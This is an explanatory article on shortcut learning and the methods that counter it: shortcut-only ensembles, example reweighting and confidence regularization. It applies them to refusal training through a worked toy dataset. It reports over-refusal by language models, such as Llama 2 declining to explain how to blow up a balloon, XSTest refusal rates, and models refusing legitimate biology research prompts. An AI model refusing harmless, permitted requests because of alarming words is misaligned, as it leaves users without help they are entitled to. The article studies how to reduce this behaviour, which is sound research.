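# Shortcut-only model ensembles, example reweighting and group robust optimization: from text classifiers to refusal training

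## What is a shortcut, and how can refusal training create one?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right label in a model's training data without determining it. A network trained to recognize cows in photographs may rely on the grass, because most cows in its training data stand on grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered many such failures and argued that they are all one problem, in which networks learn rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. Similarly, a text classifier can label a sentence by a negation word or a swear word, and a safety-trained language model can refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. Researchers who work on text classifiers have developed several training methods against shortcuts.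 Some pair the model with a deliberately weak one that can use only the shortcut, while others give rare examples more weight or minimize the loss on whichever part of the data the model handles worst. Safety training seems to face the same problem, but its practitioners have rarely adopted these methods.

### Three tasks and their shortcuts

In natural language inference, a model judges how a hypothesis relates to a premise. It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it might be either. For the two standard training sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, often using quick methods. For example, a worker who has to contradict a caption about a boy in a large pool can easily write "Nobody is in a pool". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI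 via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every training example with the words "nobody is" has the contradiction label, and attributes this to the workers' habit.

Such clues can be enough for a model to label most examples correctly. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise, which ought to make the task impossible. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. As they point out, no single example is wrong, since "Nobody is in a pool" really does contradict the caption. The problem is the mix of examples, which has too few negations under the other two labels.

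A toxicity detector scores how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked on a detector for Wikipedia's discussion pages, early versions of which gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about one comment in ten was toxic, as in their test set, more than half of the comments with the word were toxic, so the detector had few harmless uses to learn from. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) still found similar bias, some of it subtle, in public models.

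Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests. In its simplest form it is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The developer mixes ordinary prompts and helpful answers with harmful prompts and refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the mix was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. If "kill", "bomb" and "blow up" occur mostly in the harmful prompts, the model can learn to refuse any prompt that contains them. They are then triggers, which are words or phrases that a model has learned to associate with refusal (or with toxicity) whether or not the text is harmful. A refusal of a harmless request is a false refusal, also called over-refusal or exaggerated safety. For example, in *XSTest*, Röttger,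 Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, how to blow up a balloon. Under its original system prompt (the standing instructions that came with it), the model called the question "not meaningful" and did not answer it.

### A toy dataset

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Of the 500 harmful prompts, 450 contain a trigger and 50 do not. Of the 500 harmless prompts, 25 contain a trigger and 475 do not. Each of these four sets is a group, meaning all the examples with the same label and the same shortcut value.

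The rule "refuse if there is a trigger" gets 450 + 475 = 925 prompts right, an accuracy of 92.5%. But it refuses every harmless prompt with a trigger and answers every harmful prompt without one, so its accuracy on each of those two groups is zero.

A trained classifier usually computes log-odds and converts them into a probability, rather than applying a bare rule. If p is the probability that a prompt is harmful, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Among the 475 prompts with a trigger, the odds of harm are 450 to 25, or 18 to 1, which gives log-odds of ln 18 ≈ 2.89 and a probability of 94.7%. Among the 525 prompts without a trigger, the odds are 50 to 475, which gives log-odds of −2.25 and a probability of 9.5%. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, which is the right starting point here because half the prompts are harmful.

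Training usually measures how wrong these probabilities are with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. An even guess between two labels has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident mistake. When a language model learns to write an answer, the loss has a term like this for every token (a word or piece of a word), but the toy example reduces the answer to one choice, refuse or comply. A model that has learned only the trigger has the following losses.

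| Group | Prompts | Probability of the correct label | Loss per prompt | Loss of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, trigger | 450 | 94.7% | 0.054 | 24.3 |
| Harmful, no trigger | 50 | 9.5% | 2.351 | 117.6 |
| Harmless, trigger | 25 | 5.3% | 2.944 | 73.6 |
| Harmless, no trigger | 475 | 90.5% | 0.100 | 47.5 |

### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

Ordinary training, which the papers call empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over all examples. On the toy dataset, a model that gives every prompt an even chance of refusal has a total loss of 693. By learning the trigger, which is easy to detect, the model can cut that loss by 62%, to 263, without having to represent what the user is asking for.

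Each example pushes the log-odds toward its correct label with a strength equal to the gap between the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and the predicted probability. At the start, every gap is 0.5. Among prompts with a trigger, 450 harmful examples push toward refusal and 25 harmless ones push away from it. These pushes cancel only when the predicted probability reaches 94.7%, where 450 gaps of 0.053 balance 25 gaps of 0.947. After that, the model can lower the loss on these prompts further only by using another feature that separates the 25 from the 450.

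Learning such a feature would still reduce the loss, since the 75 exceptions are 7.5% of the prompts but carry 73% of the remaining loss. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) write in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that the loss gives a model little incentive to learn more than a rule that usually works, which is slightly too strong for the toy dataset. But a model can also reduce the remaining loss without understanding the request. A large network can memorize 75 prompts, or it can learn another shortcut. McCoy and colleagues give a real case of a second shortcut in MultiNLI. They counted 2,158 training examples that fit the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, the label is entailment" and 261 that contradict it. But 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can account for all 133 with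 a rule about negation and keep the rule about overlap.

The order in which a model learns features also matters. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies to safety training an argument from neural network theory that gradient updates favour simple features over complicated ones. Once the simple features have brought the loss close to its minimum, little gradient remains for learning anything subtler, such as intent. Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked a reasoning model during reinforcement learning that rewarded safe responses. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly while the model came to depend on the formatting around the prompt. From step 40 to step 100, the reward stayed near its maximum and false refusals kept rising, which they interpret as the model learning sensitive words. This interpretation is plausible, but it is inferred from the shape of the curves.

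Lu and colleagues saw the same coupling in supervised fine-tuning. They trained three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, and refusals of prompts that only looked harmful rose above 20%. They also estimated how strongly a training step on one prompt shifts the output on another. This influence stayed high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes throughout training. Single words may not explain all of the coupling, because two prompts can also resemble each other in topic and phrasing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts harmless phrases such as "create a video" among the triggers.

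### Tests that hide a shortcut and tests that expose it

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. This is an in-distribution test, because the examples are new to the model but have the same source and regularities as the training data. An out-of-distribution test differs from the training data in some systematic way. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned to use location. No test with the old layout could have shown this, since location and shape predicted the same label for every picture.

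The toy dataset behaves the same way. On a test set with the same proportions, the rule "refuse if there is a trigger" again scores 92.5%, and so does a model that judges intent but errs at random on 7.5% of prompts. That model wrongly refuses about 2 of the 25 harmless prompts with a trigger, while the rule refuses all 25. Dixon and colleagues also saw almost no change in an overall score when they repaired their toxicity detector with extra harmless examples of identity words. On an ordinary held-out set, a standard measure of how well the detector's scores separate toxic from harmless comments was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after it.

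McCoy and colleagues built an out-of-distribution test for natural language inference called HANS. Its sentence pairs come from templates, and in half of them a rule based on word overlap gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" uses the same words as "The lawyer visited the doctors" but does not entail it. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, which scored about 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The models were almost always right when the overlap rule gave the correct answer, but when it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT got none of the pairs with swapped subject and object right. Human annotators also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they did about equally well on both halves. After further training with HANS-like examples,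 the models generally did very well, which suggests that the training data was the main cause of their failures.

For refusals, the best-known test of this kind is XSTest. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word in a harmless sense, such as "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program), while others use a figure of speech or set the violence inside a video game. Another 200 prompts are harmful counterparts, such as one about killing a person, so that a model cannot score well by answering everything. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused all but one of the 200 harmful prompts and partly refused that one, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues blame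 "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words, and suspect that "killing" rarely had a harmless sense in the safety data. They could not check because Meta had not published the data.

Those figures are out of date, because developers have since made progress. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on prompts from ten public test sets, and found that the models now refuse few of the harmless prompts in the classic tests for false refusal. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as having among the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model. Some models still do poorly on specialist subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests from biology researchers. Some false refusals also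 now come from outside the model. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic runs separate classifiers that screen for misuse, and it expects them to keep blocking some harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin.

### Alarming words are still evidence

None of this is a reason to train models to ignore alarming words. In the toy dataset, a trigger raises the odds of harm from even to 18:1, so a model that ignored triggers would be worse at spotting harmful prompts. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) distinguishes its problem from that of fairness work, which often tries to remove a feature such as gender from a model's internal representations. The shortcuts it addresses involve features that are essential to the task, so removing those features would not solve the problem. It is reasonable to want a toxicity detector to give the word "gay" no weight, but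 a model that has to recognize requests for bombs should not ignore the word "bomb".

The model must give enough weight to the rest of the prompt, and log-odds can be used to calculate how much is enough. If two pieces of evidence are independent among harmful prompts and among harmless ones, their log-odds add up. "Blow up" contributes +2.89. If the words "a balloon" are, say, 100 times as common in harmless prompts as in harmful ones, they contribute −ln 100, or −4.61. The sum is −1.72, a 15% probability of harm, so the model should answer. A model that relies on the trigger alone stays at 94.7% and refuses. The 50 harmful prompts without a trigger start at −2.25, so the model will refuse them only if what the user is asking for adds more than 2.25.

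## How does training with a shortcut-only model work?

Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, so a developer can split the learning between two models. One supplies what the shortcut contributes, and the other learns what to add to it. Clark and colleagues built a training method on this idea in 2019, and two other groups published nearly the same method around the same time.

### The two stages

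In the first stage, the developer trains a shortcut-only model, a weak model that predicts the label from the shortcut alone. For the word-overlap shortcut in MultiNLI, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features, such as whether every hypothesis word appears in the premise and the share of hypothesis words that do.

In the second stage, the developer combines the main model with the shortcut-only model in a product of experts, an ensemble that multiplies the two models' class probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. The loss depends on the combined prediction, but training changes only the main model. After training, the developer uses the main model alone.

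*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) describes the same procedure as fitting a residual, because the main model learns what the shortcut-only model leaves unexplained. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains both models at once, which is more convenient. If the two models share any layers, the shortcut-only model's loss does not update those layers, because that would teach them the shortcut.

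### The formula and its derivation

Let *p* be the main model's probabilities for the labels and *b* those of the shortcut-only model. The combined prediction is

softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

Softmax exponentiates a list of scores and scales the results to add up to one, so applying it to the sum of the two models' log-probabilities is the same as multiplying their probabilities and renormalizing. With two labels, this means adding the two models' log-odds.

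Clark and colleagues derive the formula from an assumption about the data. Split an input *x* into the shortcut *s* and everything else, *r*, and assume that *s* and *r* are independent among examples with the same label *c*. Then:

1. By Bayes' rule, p(*c* | *x*) is proportional to p(*c* | *r*) × p(*s* | *c*, *r*).
2. By the independence assumption, p(*s* | *c*, *r*) equals p(*s* | *c*).
3. By Bayes' rule again, p(*s* | *c*) is proportional to p(*c* | *s*) / p(*c*).

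Together, these steps make p(*c* | *x*) proportional to p(*c* | *r*) × p(*c* | *s*) / p(*c*). The shortcut-only model estimates p(*c* | *s*), and the main model should learn to estimate p(*c* | *r*). But the shortcut usually can't be removed from a text without changing the rest, so the main model sees the whole input. Training in the ensemble discourages the main model from using the shortcut but does not prevent it.

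The division by p(*c*), the overall frequency of the label, corrects for double counting, since both estimates already include that frequency. Clark and colleagues leave it out. This makes no difference in MultiNLI, where the three labels are equally common, and in one of their other tasks they wanted the main model to ignore label frequencies. It also makes no difference in the toy dataset, where half the prompts are harmful. But if only 5% were harmful, the frequency would contribute log-odds of −2.94. Without the correction, the shortcut-only model would supply all of that during training, so the main model would not learn it. Used alone, the main model would then start from even odds of harm and refuse too often. A developer could prevent this by keeping the division.

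### The toy dataset in a product of experts

In the toy dataset, the shortcut-only model gives prompts the same log-odds as before, 2.89 with a trigger and −2.25 without one. An untrained main model has log-odds of zero everywhere, so at the start of training the combined prediction is the same as the shortcut-only model's. The table compares how strongly each group then pushes the main model's log-odds, with positive values pushing toward refusal.

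| Group | Prompts | Push per prompt, ordinary training | Push of the group, ordinary training | Push per prompt, product of experts | Push of the group, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, trigger | 450 | +0.500 | +225.0 | +0.053 | +23.7 |
| Harmless, trigger | 25 | −0.500 | −12.5 | −0.947 | −23.7 |
| Harmful, no trigger | 50 | +0.500 | +25.0 | +0.905 | +45.2 |
| Harmless, no trigger | 475 | −0.500 | −237.5 | −0.095 | −45.2 |

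In ordinary training, the prompts with a trigger push the trigger's weight up with a net strength of 212.5. In the product of experts, their pushes cancel from the start, so they don't lead the main model to put any weight on the trigger.

Training still pushes the weights on other features. Suppose 20 of the 25 harmless prompts with a trigger mention a harmless object, such as a balloon, and no harmful prompt does. Those 20 prompts push the weight on that feature toward compliance with a strength of 18.9. Ordinary training would reach the same point later, once the model that the developer deploys had learned the trigger. In a product of experts, the knowledge of the trigger ends up in the shortcut-only model, which the developer discards.

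If "a balloon" contributes −4.61, as in the earlier example, the main model alone gives "blow up a balloon" a 1% probability of harm. But it gives a prompt with a trigger and no other evidence a 50% probability, when the training data would justify 94.7%, so it has lost some real evidence. This loss is justified if the relation between the shortcut and the label will change after training while the relation between the rest of the text and the label stays the same, an assumption that He and colleagues state explicitly. For refusals, the assumption is only partly true, since alarming words remain some evidence of harm in real use. According to the derivation, a developer who knew how strong that evidence is could add the corresponding log-odds back after training, but all three groups use the main model alone.

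The table also shows a drawback of the product of experts. The 75 exceptions to the trigger rule supply 7.5% of the total push at the start of ordinary training, but half of it in the product of experts, and the main model learns much less from the other 925 prompts than it does in ordinary training. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their method in effect shrinks the training data. They would prefer a method that made the model solve the easy examples too, but without using the shortcut.

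He and colleagues work out two extreme cases. If the shortcut-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the main model learns nothing from that example. If it gives every label the same probability, the main model learns exactly as it would in ordinary training. The method therefore cannot help when every training example follows the shortcut. To test it when some examples don't, they added the name of a label to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. The name matched the correct label at a chosen rate in training and was random in testing. At a rate of 90%, models with ordinary training lost about 20% in accuracy. Models trained in a product of experts lost at most about 5%, even though the shortcut-only model was given the whole hypothesis and not just the added word.

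### When the shortcut is only sometimes reliable

The independence assumption often fails. Suppose that a trigger is unrelated to harm in prompts about video games, and that half of the video game prompts with a trigger are harmful. The correct log-odds of harm for these prompts are zero. The shortcut-only model uses only the trigger as input, so it still contributes +2.89, and the main model must learn to contribute −2.89 to cancel it. After the developer discards the shortcut-only model, the main model still contributes −2.89 and predicts a 5.3% probability of harm instead of 50%.

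Clark and colleagues produced this overcompensation in a synthetic test they call "Dependent". They added a token to each end of the hypotheses in MultiNLI. In 80% of the training examples, the starting token indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the end token was "0". In the other 20%, the starting token was random and the end token was "1". The shortcut-only model received only the starting token, but the main model received both, so it could detect when the shortcut was unreliable. When the end token was "1", the main model gave the label indicated by the starting token an average probability of 22.5%. Since the starting token was random, an unbiased model would have given that label 33%.

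Their remedy is the learned-mixin, a product of experts in which the main model learns, for each input, how much to trust the shortcut-only model. The combined prediction becomes

softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*)

The main model computes the factor *g*(*x*) from its last hidden layer, using a function whose output is never negative. A factor of 1 gives the plain product, and a factor of 0 removes the shortcut-only model's effect. In the Dependent test, the factor averaged 1.91 when the starting token was informative and fell to zero when it was random, so the main model did not have to cancel the shortcut-only model's predictions on those random examples. On a test set where every starting token was random, ordinary training reached 63.23% accuracy, the plain product 71.85% and the learned-mixin 75.75%. A model trained on data where every starting token was random reached 78.86%.

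However, the main model can also learn the shortcut and set the factor to zero everywhere, which is equivalent to ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the entropy of softmax(*g*(*x*) log *b*). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and it is highest when the factor is zero, so the penalty pushes the factor up. The penalty mattered most in a reading test whose passages contain misleading extra sentences. Ordinary training scored 42.54 out of 100 and the plain product 47.17. Without the penalty, the learned-mixin scored 42.25, with an average factor of 0.13. With it, the average factor rose to 5.16 and the score to 51.84, but the score on ordinary passages fell from 80.61 to 75.94.

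Those gains are probably overstated. The strength of the penalty has to be set, and the best values ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments. They had no separate examples with a similar shift in the data to tune on, so they chose each strength by its result on the test set, which they call an important caveat. A developer who does not know in advance where a model will fail could not choose the strength this way. The plain product and the learned-mixin without a penalty don't have this setting.

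### Results in natural language inference

The table shows BERT's results after each kind of training on MultiNLI. The last two columns give BERT's average results over the three kinds of sentence pair in HANS, first for the half where the overlap rule is right (entailment), then for the half where it is wrong (no entailment).

| Training method | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment |
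|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.24% | 62.40% | 98.4% | 26.4% |
| Product of experts | 82.97% | 67.92% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.29% | 64.00% | 98.1% | 29.9% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 83.97% | 66.15% | 96.1% | 36.2% |

The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.5 points and lowered it on MultiNLI by 1.3. On HANS, BERT gained 45 points on the half without entailment but lost 34 on the half with it. Among the pairs that merely rearrange words, it recognized only 54% of the entailments. The derivation predicts a loss of this kind, because the main model no longer counts overlap as evidence for entailment. A developer could get a similar trade-off by requiring more confidence before the model answers "entailment", so the overall score is better evidence of what BERT learned than the score on either half. The learned-mixin avoided the loss but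 also missed most of the gain.

The results also varied a lot between runs, and Clark and colleagues averaged eight runs. A simpler baseline that only reweights the examples did slightly better on HANS, at 69.19%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got a similar result with their version of the product, which raised accuracy on HANS from 61.88% to 66.31% and lowered it on MultiNLI by only 0.3 points.

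Smaller main models seem to lose more accuracy. When He et al. used a shortcut-only model with hand-made features of word overlap, negation and length, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, but that of an older model that mainly compares individual words fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. They attribute the larger drop to a simple model's inability to learn much beyond what the shortcut-only model already covers.

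Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small language model on SNLI, with a second model that saw only the hypothesis as the shortcut-only model. The main model's agreement with the shortcut-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy barely changed, from 89.30% to 89.10%. Despite the title, the equations reweight examples and do not multiply any probabilities, so the study is not quite a replication of product-of-experts training. Each example gets less weight the more confident the shortcut-only model is, whether or not that model is right. This also reduces the weight of examples where the shortcut-only model is confidently wrong, which teach the main model most in a real product of experts.

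The fall in agreement shows very little. A perfect classifier would agree with the shortcut-only model as often as that model is right. Mathew gives the shortcut-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. If the lower figure is correct, the target is 45.8%, not zero, and agreement below that would be a sign of new errors. If the higher figure is correct, even the model with ordinary training agreed with the shortcut-only model less often than a perfect classifier would. A test like HANS would have been more informative, but the study has only small tests of its own. In one of them, with 150 examples that combine negation and word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples.

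### When nobody has named the shortcut

In the methods described so far, the developer had to know the shortcut to build a model of it. But a weak model tends to find shortcuts without help, because they are the easiest thing to learn. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used a version of BERT with 4 million parameters as the shortcut-only model for one with 110 million, and trained both on all of MultiNLI. The small model got 67% of the ordinary test right. On HANS, it got 99.8% of the entailments right but only 0.4% of the other pairs, so it followed the overlap rule almost perfectly.

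They also sorted 1,000 training examples that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, the small model had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the sentences shared many words. The small model had learned the two best-known shortcuts in the dataset, although the researchers hadn't specified either one.

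With this small model in the product, the main model's accuracy on HANS rose from 27% to 56% on the non-entailment pairs but fell from 98% to 81% on the entailment pairs. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding some of the ordinary loss back into training recovered most of the lost MultiNLI accuracy, but accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs dropped from 56% to 41%.

The weak model must not be too capable. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right but only 3% of the entailment pairs, and its accuracy on MultiNLI was 28%, worse than guessing. A weak model of that size learns much of the real task as well as the shortcuts. Training on the product of the two models' predictions then leaves the main model little to learn from except the examples the weak model gets wrong.

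Another way to get a weak model is to train a strong one only briefly. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a copy of the main model on 2,000 of MultiNLI's 392,000 examples, with three passes through them. They repeated the examples because a copy trained with a single pass over 5,000 examples had such low confidence that it would have almost no effect in a product of experts. It gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one third of a random guess. The researchers chose the number of examples and passes so that the copy was right about 60–70% of the time on new training examples but had a confidence above 0.9 in more than 90% of its predictions. This rule is more practical than tuning the entropy penalty because it doesn't need a test set that exposes the shortcut.

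Their product raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, about as much as methods that target word overlap directly, but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%. They suspected that the copy had found several shortcuts, so the main model learned too little from too many examples. They therefore gradually weakened the copy's predictions during training by raising its probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8 and renormalizing them. This brought MultiNLI accuracy back up to 81.9% but reduced HANS accuracy to 66.8%. In a related experiment with reweighted examples, they let the power fall to 0, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that a model can still pick up a shortcut late in training.

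In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a model that chooses among three labels learns shortcuts more slowly than one that answers a yes-or-no question. To improve the weak model, they trained a small classifier for each label, such as "contradiction or not", and combined these "bias experts" into one shortcut-only model. The main model then reached 72.6% accuracy on HANS and 82.7% on MultiNLI. Most of the improvement came from pairs that rearrange words. When the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise, such as "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced", the main model rejected only 26% of the false entailments.

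Splitting the weak model would probably help less with refusals, because the choice between refusing and complying already has only two labels. Jeon and colleagues saw their smallest improvement over earlier methods on a two-label task. *DBR* (2025) uses a simpler shortcut-only model with a single layer. Its input is only the top shortcut words in each text, and it trains for one pass over at most 3,000 examples.

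### Several shortcuts at once

A dataset usually has more than one shortcut, and removing one may not help with the others. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with its predictions multiplied by those of a model that saw only the hypothesis. This improved accuracy on the MultiNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, but accuracy on HANS fell from 61.88% to 60.43%.

The formula can include several shortcut-only models by adding the logarithm of each one's probabilities. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined the hypothesis-only model with one for word overlap, accuracy rose to 68.04% on HANS and from 77.55% to 78.61% on the hard MultiNLI examples. But Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) got a much worse result in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, when they combined three shortcut-only models, for word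 overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. BERT scored 61.5% on HANS, compared with 71.0% with the word-overlap model alone and 63.8% after ordinary training. Accuracy on MultiNLI also fell, from 83.5% to 81.2%.

Double counting may explain part of this. Suppose two shortcut-only models both respond to the trigger in the toy dataset, and each contributes +2.89. Their sum is 5.78, which corresponds to a 99.7% probability of harm, but the data support only 94.7%. The main model then has to learn −2.89 for the trigger, so after training it treats alarming words as evidence that a prompt is harmless. Multiplying the shortcut-only models' predictions is safe only if they rely on separate evidence, but a model that reads the hypothesis also has access to its length. Liu and colleagues did better by training three models, each with example weights against one shortcut, and combining their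 predictions. This reached 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MultiNLI, but it requires running three models instead of one.

Large language models still have trouble with combined shortcuts. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tests them on sentence pairs in which five shortcuts all point to entailment, although only a third of the pairs have that label. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 76.2% on HANS but only 53.2% on these pairs. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.1%, and reasoning before the answer added at most 2.3 points for any model. Sun and colleagues also tried four existing debiasing methods on three open models, and the best method added 1.6 to 7.7 points when the models saw no worked examples. None of the four was a product of experts, so the test does not show whether a product of experts would help a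 model of this size.

Some of the errors may also come from the labels. In the neutral pairs, the premise describes someone with a name such as Alex, and the hypothesis repeats part of the description with the word "he". These pairs are labeled "neutral" because the premise never says Alex is a man. A model that takes "he" to mean Alex will get all of them wrong, so it can score at most two thirds.

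## How does confidence regularization limit the loss of ordinary accuracy?

Product-of-experts training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on the ordinary test. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trace most of that loss to the examples that the shortcut-only model already gets right. Putting the shortcut-only model back into the ensemble at test time restored BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI but made its results on HANS as poor as before. They also doubt that a model has learned more about language if it improves on HANS by getting worse elsewhere. Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every example in training but teaches the model to be less certain when the shortcut alone would be enough.

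### The method

1. The developer trains a shortcut-only model and records the probability it gives to the correct label of each example. This number is the bias weight, β.
2. The developer trains a teacher, which has the same architecture and size as the main model, on the whole dataset with ordinary training, and records its probabilities *p* for every example.
3. The developer raises the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescales them to add up to one. The target for label *j* is

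 *p*ⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ *p*ₖ^(1−β)

4. The main model, a fresh copy, learns to reproduce these targets instead of the original labels.

Training one model on another's probabilities is called distillation. The loss is again the cross-entropy, now summed over all labels, with each label weighted by its target probability. It is lowest when the main model's probabilities equal the target probabilities, so it penalizes both too much confidence and too little.

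The target is the teacher's own prediction when β is 0 and gives every label the same probability when β is 1. With two labels, the formula multiplies the teacher's log-odds by 1 − β. The formula has no setting to tune, unlike the learned-mixin with its entropy penalty.

### Targets for the toy dataset

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on all 1,000 prompts. Its log-odds are then 4.60. For a harmful prompt with a trigger, β is 0.947, so the target keeps 5.3% of the log-odds. That leaves log-odds of 0.24, or a probability of 0.56. For a harmless prompt with a trigger, the target keeps 94.7% of the log-odds.

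| Group | Prompts | β | Target for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, trigger | 450 | 0.947 | 0.56 |
| Harmful, no trigger | 50 | 0.095 | 0.98 |
| Harmless, trigger | 25 | 0.053 | 0.99 |
| Harmless, no trigger | 475 | 0.905 | 0.61 |

The target probability of harm averages 53% over the 475 prompts with a trigger and 45% over the 525 without one. A main model that used only the trigger would learn to predict those two averages, compared with 94.7% and 9.5% after ordinary training, so there is little to gain from learning the trigger. But the correct label still has the highest target probability on every prompt, if only slightly, and accuracy depends only on which label is ranked first. The method can therefore weaken a shortcut without losing ordinary accuracy.

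The method depends on a good teacher, because the correct label affects the target only through β. A teacher that had learned only the trigger would give the 25 harmless prompts with a trigger a 5.3% probability of being harmless. Softening would raise this only to 6%, so the main model would learn to refuse them. The teacher labels the same examples it trained on, so after several passes through the data it has probably fitted most of the exceptions. This is less certain for a large language model trained on each example only once.

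### Results in natural language inference

Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with two shortcut-only models. One used word overlap, and they tested the BERT model trained with it on HANS. The other used only the hypothesis, and they tested the BERT model trained with it on "hard" MultiNLI examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Most figures are averages of five runs.

| Training method | MultiNLI (overlap) | HANS | MultiNLI (hypothesis only) | Hard MultiNLI |
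|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0% | 64.9% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Product of experts | 82.8% | 69.2% | 83.5% | 79.8% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3% | 69.1% | 84.6% | 78.3% |

When used to reduce reliance on word overlap, confidence regularization improved accuracy on HANS as much as the product of experts did, without lowering ordinary accuracy, and its HANS results varied less between runs. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs in which the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise. Accuracy on pairs that merely rearrange words rose by only 0.9 points.

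Against the hypothesis-only shortcut, confidence regularization gained 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the product of experts. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly on the development set but fell from 84.6% to 84.1% on the official test set, where only one run could be submitted. The method therefore seems to reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

Distillation alone produces part of the gain, without using any information about the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues distilled the teacher without softening its predictions, accuracy on HANS still rose to 64.4%. When they kept the original labels and weighted each example by the softened probability of its correct label, accuracy reached 65.3%, compared with 69.1% for the full method.

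### Fact verification, paraphrases and calibration

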